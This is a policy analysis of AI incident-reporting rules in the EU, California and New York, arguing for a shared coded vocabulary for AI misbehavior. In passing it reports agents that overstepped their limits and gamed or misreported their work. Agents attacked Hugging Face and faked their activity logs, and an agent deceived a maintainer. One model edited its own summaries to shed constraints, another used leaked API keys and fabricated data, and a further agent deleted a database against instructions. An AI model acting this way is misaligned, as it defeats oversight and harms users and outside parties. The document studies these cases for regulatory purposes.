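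Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that this includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a separate template for these reports and has said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

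Article 55 sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide finalized in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it. They agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and other serious harms within 15. Cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, out of the developer's control.

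Signatories must also describe the chain of events and analyze its root cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) objected that the EU, in the Code's third draft, had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on. The final text goes somewhat further by mentioning the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. But it sets no standard vocabulary for describing them, so two companies could analyze similar failures thoroughly without using any of the same terms.

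### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 at about the same time. All three require frontier developers to report incidents. In California and New York, these are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold.

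Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. The copy of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has four categories:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, meaning an incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage;
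- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York gives them 72 hours. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one did, so it may have to report before finishing its investigation. New York's reports go to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

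Both states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In New York, this warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

The reports can be very short. SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, lists the same four items for New York. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a secure portal for filing reports.

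New York opened its own portal on 10 November 2026, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. Lawmakers have also proposed a RAISE Act 2.0. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, the bill would require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research done by AI, and a repeat violation could cost a company $90 million over 30 days. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) adds that the bill could limit the computing resources companies use. These measures might give the state more information, but fines and audits don't make companies describe the same behavior in the same way.

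Illinois law already includes an audit requirement, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The table compares the five duties.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
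| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | As in California | As in California |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for some incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | Not confirmed |
| Extra deadline for imminent danger to life | None | None | 24 hours, to police or a similar authority | 24 hours, to police or a similar authority | Not confirmed |
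| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Cal OES | DIGIT | Not confirmed |
| Content | Draft form in five sections | Relevant information and corrective measures | Date, reasons, short statement, internal use | The same four items | Little more than a summary |
| Vocabulary for behavior named in the law | None | None | None | None | None known |
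| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

### Why a trigger is not a code

Three states share the same four categories, but these only have to determine whether a company must file a report. A common vocabulary needs codes that describe what happened, and the same behavior should get the same code whether or not anyone got hurt.

Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down a hospital's computers. The event belongs in California's third category if a patient is injured as a result, but not if the staff restart the computers in time to prevent injury, even though the agent did the same thing in both cases. A count of losses of control based on this category would therefore depend partly on whether anyone happened to be hurt.

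The fourth category, by contrast, covers too many kinds of behavior. An agent might falsify its activity log, hide an ability during a safety test, or give its overseers a false account of a finished task. Each counts as deception of the developer if the other conditions are met. These acts probably need different remedies, so a safety researcher would want to count them separately.

Aviation and drug safety both separate what triggers a report from how the report describes the event. What a state must send to ICAO depends partly on whether the event is an accident or an incident, but a runway excursion gets the same code in either case. How fast a drug company must report a side effect depends partly on how serious it is, and the MedDRA term names the side effect. An AI law could likewise keep its present triggers and add a field for the AI system's behavior.

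### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

Three of the four state categories require injury or enormous damage, so the attack on Hugging Face could have qualified only under the fourth. Arnold and Llerena assessed it against that category's conditions in July. They found that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, in a test not designed to elicit deception, but that with no injuries and limited financial damage, it was hard to argue that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether the attack met the catastrophic risk condition.

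The result under European law is less clear. The Code of Practice counts cyberattacks among serious breaches, but the Act's definition still requires some kind of serious harm. Most of the agents also ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could have disputed a duty to report on either ground.

The fourth state category excludes deception of anyone other than the developer. In AISI's tests, an agent invented identities to fool a software maintainer. That deception would not have qualified, however dangerous the agent's code was.

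The law's narrow scope was partly deliberate. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A narrow scope is reasonable up to a point, because an office that received a report on every failed test would soon stop reading them. But as Arnold and Llerena argue, a government would probably hear about an incident that kills dozens of people even without a reporting law, so the law would be more useful for the incidents that come before such a disaster.

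At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the thresholds do not change, Cal OES may have very few reports to code.

In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took another route and sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as saying that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". A lawsuit may well bring out more detail than a short statement on a form. But the figure of 80 has the same weakness as the counts that OpenAI, METR and Anthropic published, because it means little until Bonta says what he counted as one incident.

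### What California could count

If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI had filed only the minimum, it would have had to give a single date for events that ran from May to July, explain why the incident qualified, and describe it in a sentence or two. It would also have had to decide whether a safety test counts as "internal use", a phrase that SB 53 does not define.

From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The four required items let the office count reports by month, by legal category and by whether internal use was involved. To count those in which an agent attacked an outside company, its staff would have to read and sort every statement, much as FDA staff translated paper reports into MedDRA.

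Outsiders cannot do this work instead, because SB 53 exempts the individual reports from the state's public records law and researchers will see only the yearly summary. The headings Cal OES chooses for that summary will therefore become a vocabulary of sorts, even if the office doesn't intend them to. It would be better to choose them before the reports arrive than to derive them afterward from many short statements.

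The legislature's findings in SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law standardizes the questions that reports must answer, but lets each developer decide how to answer them.

### Two ways to require coding

A legislature could name a vocabulary in the law, as the European Union did with MedDRA in Article 25. This would bind every company at once and make the duty hard for a later official to drop. But the law would need a vocabulary that already exists and is maintained, and AI has no list with MedDRA's standing. Spelling out the terms in the law itself would be worse, because lawmakers would have to amend it each time a new kind of misbehavior appeared.

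Alternatively, a regulator could put a menu of terms in its reporting form. The FDA did something similar when it built its database around MedDRA and later required companies to send reports the database could process. A form is much easier to revise than a statute, and if nearly all developers must file through one portal, they will have to use the terms on its form.

New York is in the best position to try this. IRMI notes that DIGIT, the office running the RAISE Act, may adopt rules as needed, and the four items the law requires in a report are a minimum. DIGIT could probably require developers to choose a term such as "Unauthorized action against an outside party" as well as writing the short statement. Its portal has only just opened, so no company has built systems around an older version of the form.

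Requiring developers to answer a menu would be harder in California. The state's four required items are also a minimum, so Cal OES could add a menu to its form. But the reporting section of SB 53 lets the office make regulations on only one narrow subject, so a developer that disliked the menu might argue that answering it was optional.

Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's, and developers may then comply with that instead. If a federal agency issued a form with coded answers, California could accept it without new legislation. However, the federal rules don't have to require reports to California, so the state could end up with a better vocabulary but receive no reports. Such a designation is a remote possibility for now, because the United States still has no comprehensive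 federal AI law.

The European Commission could add a list to its templates without amending the AI Act. Its guidance doesn't bind companies, but few would want to design their own form and defend it to the AI Office.

If each regulator wrote its own list of terms, companies would soon have to code the same incident several times, as drug companies did with COSTART and WHO-ART. The states have so far copied one another, which helps. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes an amendment signed in March that brought key definitions closer to California's, although New York kept its shorter deadline. States might also pool the reports they receive. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would be more useful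 if officials could search all the reports by the same terms.

A form also has to allow for what developers know at each stage. After 72 hours, a company can usually say that its agent entered somebody else's server, but it may not know why. Anthropic published one explanation of its incidents in July and withdrew it in September. California and New York both permit amended reports but don't require them, and a company with an embarrassing new finding has little reason to volunteer it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that, where fast reporting would interfere with stopping the damage, the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report afterwards. Annex 13 works roughly this way, with free text in the notification and ADREP codes in the later data report.

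### The White House accord and the US–China channel

Neither of two political agreements reached in September 2026 seems to supply common terms for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor may well need to classify incidents, but each company's auditor could do so differently.

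Four days earlier, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks. The two governments used different names for the talks. Axios reported the American name as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement, as quoted in The Express Tribune, called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

A channel like this can probably do without a shared vocabulary at first. Its users need to warn each other quickly about a particular event, and a clear paragraph does that better than a code. But they have to agree on which events deserve a warning. If officials in Washington reported an escaped AI agent only once it had damaged something, while officials in Beijing expected to hear of any escape, Washington's silence about an escape could cause the alarm that the channel exists to prevent.

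### Whether to require terms now

The best reason to adopt a common vocabulary early is that every new report adds to the cost of converting old records later. Drug companies had large files of old records to convert when they adopted MedDRA, but AI regulators have almost none. There are also few frontier developers, so training their staff would cost little compared with what the FDA expected drug companies to spend.

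Meanwhile, developers are adopting their own terms. OpenAI uses "out-of-bounds probing" and Anthropic uses "recklessness", and each company will want to keep its terms so that it can compare next year's models with this year's. The longer it keeps them, the more comparisons it loses by switching. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, argues that early design choices in policy can create "enduring path dependencies". This supports setting a common vocabulary before developers become attached to their own, but it also means that a poor one adopted in a hurry could last for decades.

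That danger is real because new kinds of AI misbehavior keep appearing. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into faults in how developers built the system, conditions in which it was working, and errors in the agent's own reasoning. They expect the most common developer faults to change over time, and propose letting reporters and investigators identify new ones. A committee that fixed a list a few years ago would probably not have included a term for agents that leave messages for later agents.

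SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, although that definition has already proved contentious. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to refine the reporting rules, partly because some kinds of events will matter less once researchers understand them.

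Companies might also choose terms that limit their legal liability. A company that selects "deceived developer" from a list partly admits that the incident met the fourth statutory category, so it may prefer "unexpected output". New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, and after Bonta's lawsuit companies will not assume that their descriptions are legally harmless. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission would reduce the temptation to choose safer terms if other jurisdictions adopted it, but would not remove it. Regulators would still need to check some codes against the underlying logs.

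Most of these objections concern causes and motives, so terms for what an agent visibly did are safer. "Entered a system without permission" and "deleted a log" will probably still make sense in ten years, whatever researchers come to believe about why agents do these things. ICAO's minimum for coded reports likewise includes the type of event and leaves out the explanatory factors. A regulator could start with a few dozen terms for actions, allow "other" and "unknown", and keep the developer's own words beside the code so that someone can recode the report later. If the law didn't specify a version of the list, the regulator could add terms without new legislation.

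The case for starting with such a list is stronger than the case for waiting, but the list is useful only if incidents are reported. Without a wider duty to report, the Hugging Face attack would not have been coded, even with an excellent vocabulary. Arnold and Llerena would widen the duty to events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or that reveal failures of safety or security. They think this is manageable as long as the reports stay short, and choosing terms from a list would make a report only a little longer.

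## Bodies, maintainers and tools for an AI misbehavior vocabulary

Nobody yet supplies regulators with a menu of AI misbehavior terms for their reporting forms, the way ICH and MSSO do for side effects and ECCAIRS does for aviation reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has come closest to an international agreement, but its terms describe harm and leave the AI system's behavior to free text. Several databases already classify AI incidents, and the newest has fields for how an agent came to act, but small teams run most of these databases and no regulator requires their terms.

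### What the OECD has agreed

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, which are essentially the questions on a report form. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works under the OECD, approved them in December 2024.

Like MedDRA's developers, the OECD's drafters started from existing lists. They collected 88 criteria from four sources, including the OECD's portal on product recalls and the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others they considered essential. They wanted to finish before countries built their own reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterward "would prove costly and inefficient". Drug companies faced a similar task when they had to convert their old records.

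The expert group's co-chairs came from the European Commission, two American government bodies and a Slovenian research institute. Other contributors included officials from India, Brazil and Japan, staff of IBM and Microsoft, and people from two standards organizations. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is on the published list. ICH's working group, by contrast, included the drug industry, whose products the reports would describe.

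Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the submitter, the AI system's relation to the incident, the severity, and the type of harm. The last three have lists of permitted answers. The date and the name of the AI system are optional.

Suppose one agent deletes its own customer's database, and another breaks into a stranger's server and destroys data there. Reports of the two incidents could have the same answers: "direct cause" for the system's relation to the incident, "incident" for severity and "economic/property" for harm. The optional autonomy field might match too. An analyst who wanted to count only the break-ins would have to read the descriptions.

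The framework could accommodate a list of behaviors. Perset and colleagues expect that some authorities will want further details from people with privileged access, such as developers, and they allow other reporting forms to make more criteria mandatory. Someone could therefore add behavior as a thirtieth criterion without revising the other 29. But no country has to use the framework. The OECD designed it to complement national schemes and only encourages authorities to test it.

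The OECD also runs a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which companies describe how they manage AI risks. According to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), more than 50 companies have pledged to complete it. The framework gives the OECD a working relationship with developers that its incident group seems to have lacked, though it doesn't supply terms for incidents.

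### Other places to agree on terms

The international network of AI safety institutes is a group of government bodies that test AI models, including the United Kingdom's AISI. Nine countries and the European Union founded it in 2024. Some members have seen misbehavior in their own tests, so they would be good judges of whether a proposed term fits real cases. But most members are not regulators and do not receive companies' incident reports, and the network doesn't appear to have agreed on any incident terms.

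Standards bodies such as ISO have more practice at writing definitions. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) assign laws to governments and multilateral organizations, standards and assessment procedures to standards organizations, and tools to researchers and industry. ISO already has standards for managing AI systems and their risks, but Agarwal and Nene find that most jurisdictions still have no standard taxonomy for AI incidents.

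An ISO standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. European law often does, but it can be slow to adopt new editions, as the medicines regulation was. Such delays would matter for a list of AI misbehavior, which would need frequent changes.

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, which probably requires some common language, but they have published no list of terms for misbehavior. Regulators are not members, so if the Forum wrote a vocabulary alone, outsiders would reasonably suspect its members of choosing mild words.

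| Body | Who takes part | Terms for AI incidents | Who must use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Governments, with advice from business, unions and civil society | Definitions and 29 criteria, none for behavior | Nobody |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies | None known | Nobody |
| Standards bodies | National delegations and technical experts | None widely adopted | Nobody, unless a law or contract says so |
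| Frontier Model Forum | Large developers | None published | Nobody |

None of these bodies includes both the offices that receive incident reports and the companies that write them. California's Cal OES and New York's DIGIT have no seats of their own at the OECD or in the network of institutes, because the federal government represents the United States in both.

A group for AI modeled on ICH's could be just as small. It might include the European Commission's AI Office, the state offices in California, New York and Illinois, and five or six developers, with AISI and METR as observers who know the evidence. The OECD could then offer the finished list to other countries. This would leave out most of the world, as ICH did at first, but a small group is more likely to produce a list that people use than governments that have never received a report would be if they negotiated one.

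### A possible draft from OpenAI

ICH worked from a British draft, and OpenAI may have supplied the beginnings of a similar draft for AI. On 16 September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six incidents. The company said no industry-wide framework existed and that it hoped to start one, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

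Under the framework, any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says staff then sort cases by how much investigation they need. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it sets no deadline for complex ones. Each published report covers what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behavior, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

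OpenAI may disclose a case even if it harmed nobody. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* lists unauthorized actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems among the subjects covered. This scope is much wider than that of the state laws, and it would include cases that European rules may miss. For example, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own material. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the event did not fit neatly into either of the EU code of practice's two categories, security breaches and serious harm.

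OpenAI has thus given itself a voluntary reporting duty and a rough format, but not a vocabulary. The kinds of behavior it lists could become a vocabulary's top headings, but they would need definitions. In one of the six cases, a model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. One coder might reasonably classify this as an escape from oversight and another as an unauthorized action.

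OpenAI's draft, unlike the British one, came from a company that chooses which of its own incidents to publish. A useful trial would have METR, AISI and a rival developer each code the six reports without seeing the others' answers.

### Four collections of AI incidents

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which collects reports of harm and near-harm involving AI, mostly from the press. The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

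Anyone can submit a report, and a human editor decides whether it belongs to an incident already in the database. In one case, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, and according to another, 24 went to hospital. The editor had to recognize that both described the same accident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) calls this step a bottleneck and presents a program that ranks the most likely matches. The program ranked matches considerably better when it was given descriptions as well as titles. It would save editors time, but they would still make the final choice.

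Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain two taxonomies of AI risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the causal taxonomy records who or what caused an event, whether it was intentional and when it happened. The other taxonomy sorts events by kind of harm, using seven domains and 24 subdomains. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to apply both taxonomies to incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID). According to the AIID's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the tool also scores each incident's severity and rates whether it had enough information to classify the incident reliably.

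The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is even more automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with a news service covering more than 150,000 articles. Two OpenAI models classify each of about 1,000 AI-related events as an incident, a hazard (which could plausibly have led to harm) or neither. The software then classifies the individual articles about each event, and the event takes the majority classification. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles seem to describe a hazard. A third OpenAI model fills in the type of harm, the severity and other details.

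This is cheap and fast, but the software has access only to what journalists wrote. OpenAI's models help classify incidents involving OpenAI. There is no evidence that this has biased the results, but a regulator would want someone to check. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the monitor, which the OECD still labeled a beta version in September 2026. The OECD has been developing a way for outsiders to submit reports using its common framework.

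The newest collection, published in September 2026, deals specifically with agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. The fields cover the agent's role, its autonomy, the tools it could use, how the event began and whether a safeguard held. Coders mark a field as missing when the sources don't establish the answer, which is close to ADREP's rule against guessing.

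The registry's team searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, then merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a word-for-word quotation and a source that the team could retrieve. The team excluded another 52 leads because they lacked such support. Each record has a permanent identifier, so researchers can refer to it even if its codes change.

But the registry is mainly about security. Only 92 of its records are safety failures that no attacker triggered, and these come closest to AI misbehavior. Most of the others concern attacks, vulnerabilities reported to a company, or demonstrations by researchers. The authors all work for Anaconda, a software company, so the registry's future probably depends on how useful the company finds it.

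| Collection | What it mainly classifies | Size | How it is updated | Who runs or supports it | Measured agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Harm, with some optional fields on causes | 1,200 incidents in October 2025 | Public submissions and human editors | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | None found |
| MIT taxonomies and tracker | Cause and harm | Incidents from the AIID | Coding by a language model | Researchers at MIT | None found |
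| OECD monitor | Harm, severity and people affected | About 10 or 30 new entries a day (the OECD gives both figures) | Daily, by language models | OECD, with foundation support | None found |
| Agent Incident Registry | How agents came to act, and the outcome | 487 records | Curated searches of 17 kinds of source | Staff of Anaconda | Not measured |

The last column is the most worrying. A second person checked all 487 records in the registry but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues were right not to report agreement statistics. They also marked 113 records as debatable on something as basic as whether the agent acted, was a target, or gave advice that a person followed.

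A proper test need not take much work. In *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a second rater independently scored seven of 20 methods for governing AI systems in use. Agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.53 when small disagreements counted as much as large ones. Seven items are too few to establish much. Two coders could probably work through 100 incidents in a week or two, and the maintainers would learn which definitions needed rewriting.

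### Whether several taxonomies can coexist

The AIID deliberately hosts several taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues say this is because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They add that taxonomies of cause and of harm describe different aspects of an incident, so a database can usefully hold both. They worry more about differing legal definitions, which determine who has to report.

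For example, in July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database even though its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The table shows how someone classifying incident reports might code this case.

| Scheme | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused it, was it intended, and when? | The AI system, after release; intent uncertain |
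| CSET harm taxonomy, used in the AIID | What harm occurred? | Tangible harm, through loss of data |
| OECD framework | How was the AI system related, and what was harmed? | Direct cause; economic or property harm |
| Agent Incident Registry | Who acted, and did an attacker set it off? | The agent acted, with no attacker and with real harm |

These answers are compatible, and an analyst would want all of them, but none simply records that an agent deleted data against instructions. The registry probably comes closest once a coder has filled in its other fields.

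The AIID's argument supports separate lists for cause, harm and behavior, but gives no reason to have two lists of behavior. Regulators still need a single list for each, because if California and New York used different lists of AI behavior, nobody could add the two states' figures together.

When a database hosts many taxonomies, people may also never finish applying any of them. Sidhu and colleagues write that none covers the whole AIID, while Abraham and colleagues report that a language model classified every incident using MIT's taxonomies. Both can be right if Sidhu and colleagues meant coding by people. Either way, staff at a small regulator are unlikely to complete several long lists for each report.

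A better objection to a single list is that it may become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other", but that constant revision would spoil comparisons over time. MSSO manages this problem by numbering its versions and keeping old terms in the file. The problem should be easier to manage for terms that describe behavior than for terms that describe technology, because "deleted data" can describe an agent's action whatever kind of model runs the agent.

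### Who would pay

MedDRA's fees rise with a company's revenue, and the FDA's 2003 estimate averaged about $22,000 a year for each firm.

At the same average, ten frontier AI developers would pay a total of $220,000 a year, perhaps enough for one or two experienced specialists. Some are very large and would pay more than the average on a sliding scale, but even at five times the average, the ten would pay only $1.1 million a year.

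Suppose an AI vocabulary cost $2 million a year and ten developers split the bill in proportion to revenue. Suppose also that four of them had revenues of $20 billion each and the other six had $500 million each.

| Payer | Revenue | Share of the cost | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four large developers | $20 billion | 24.1% | About $482,000 |
| Each of six smaller developers | $500 million | 0.6% | About $12,000 |

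A large developer could easily afford this, but if it withdrew after a disagreement, the maintainer would lose almost a quarter of its budget. The maintainer might therefore hesitate to add a term such as "Concealed evidence from the developer" just after a large payer's model had done so. MSSO faces much less of this risk because it has thousands of subscribers.

A legislature could reduce the danger by making the fee compulsory and having a regulator collect it. Companies that use agents could also pay small amounts, spreading the cost over thousands of payers, though many would never file a report. Foundation grants avoid dependence on developers but can end when a foundation's priorities change.

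Public funding may be the simplest option at first. MSSO considers more than a thousand requests for each version of MedDRA, while a list of a few dozen behaviors might receive 20 or 30. Three or four people could probably maintain it for well under $2 million, and several governments already spend far more on testing AI models. Government-funded work can be left understaffed, as ICAO's accident database is, but a small budget is easier to protect than a large one.

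### A minimal shared tool

A shared tool for AI reports would need a free reporting form, automatic validation, an interface for developers' logs, and codes with version numbers. One of OpenAI's six cases shows how these features could work together. According to ITPro, someone asked a model for earnings figures. The model searched for exposed API keys (credentials that programs use to access a service) and used them without authorization. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the requested source.

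Someone on the developer's staff would describe this in a few sentences and then choose terms from a menu. "Used credentials without permission" and "Presented invented data as genuine" would cover most of it. The form would list the terms in the order the events happened, as ADREP does, so that an analyst could find cases in which a failed intrusion led to a fabricated answer.

The interface could fill in the time, the model's version and the tools it used from the developer's records. The user's own words would stay with the company unless an investigator needed them. Validation software would reject any code not on the list and prompt for missing details, such as whether the event happened in a test or in ordinary use. A regulator's staff would still compare some codes with extracts from the logs and make any corrections in a copy, as in ECCAIRS 2.

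The tool would store each code with the version of the list it came from. Suppose a later version split "Used credentials without permission" into stolen credentials and credentials that someone accidentally left in public. The old report would keep its original code until someone reread the description and chose between the new codes. If a language model suggested the codes, the tool should record that model's version too, because its replacement might suggest different codes.

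| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Free form | OECD criteria, AIID submissions, state portals | Terms for behavior, and one form that several authorities accept |
| Validation | Predefined answers in the OECD framework, automatic checks in the Agent Incident Registry | Rules for behavior terms, and staff to compare codes with evidence |
| Interface for logs | Developers' own monitoring systems | A common file format and privacy rules |
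| Versioned codes | Permanent record numbers in the Agent Incident Registry | A versioned list of behaviors and a maintainer |

Logs could not replace the form. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. That study covered many kinds of service failure, so the share for misbehavior may differ, but victims outside the company will still need a way to report.

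Logs can also mislead. Ansari finds that many methods for monitoring AI systems in use are already technically available, but work only if the company operating the system cooperates. A company could deliberately falsify a log, or unknowingly send one that its agents had faked, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

The interface can probably wait longest, because few reports will arrive under present laws and a developer can easily type a handful a year. The terms and the form should come first, then a simple file that developers' software could produce, like the one-way format airlines use. A full connection to company logs would make sense only if a wider reporting duty brought in hundreds of reports.

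### Proposals that borrow from older reporting systems

Russo and colleagues compare the AIID with aviation databases and with the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives publicly known software flaws standard names. AI misbehavior can be harder to reproduce than software flaws usually are, though these are a tempting model because the people who report AI incidents often work in security. An agent may misbehave in one run and behave perfectly in the next, so a vocabulary has to name kinds of conduct and keep the number of runs in another field.

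Individual industries could also develop their own vocabularies. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that standard reports would help reveal trends and weaknesses in the systems that modern services depend on. An industry can move faster than a worldwide body and knows its own equipment. But if telecommunications firms, banks and hospitals each wrote their own terms for the same behavior of the same model, they would have the same problem that drug companies had with their private lists. They could avoid this by sharing the behavior terms and adding fields for their own equipment.

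Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven dimensions of a reporting system, including its policy goal and who submits reports. These choices also affect the vocabulary. A regulator that mainly wants to punish negligence needs terms for what the developer did wrong, while one that wants to learn from incidents needs terms for what the agent did. People might answer less candidly on a form that served both purposes, which is why European aviation law separates occurrence reports from blame.

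Ansari includes drug safety reporting, aviation reporting and the monitoring of financial transactions among the models for supervising deployed AI systems. Banks' monitoring is in some ways the closest, because software examines a very large number of events and people review a few of them. But it is a poor model for a vocabulary, because a list that helps bank staff decide what looks suspicious doesn't necessarily tell them what happened.

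Kumar and colleagues take a more cautious lesson from aviation. NASA's voluntary reporting system combines several reports of one event but does not use them to estimate how often such events happen. The registry's figures show why this restraint is necessary. Real harm occurred in 24 percent of the 336 records in its main group, which covers cases where a generative AI agent acted. Leaving out the ten websites that had supplied the most records raised the share to 40 percent, because those websites had published many demonstrations that harmed nobody.

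Abraham and colleagues make a related objection to all incident counts, which can rise because AI systems fail more often, because people use them more, or because the press has become more interested. In California, companies that test self-driving cars must report collisions and miles driven, so researchers can calculate a rate. By contrast, the AIID had only 75 self-driving incidents from more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. Agents have no obvious equivalent of miles, but developers could report how many runs or hours of work their agents completed.

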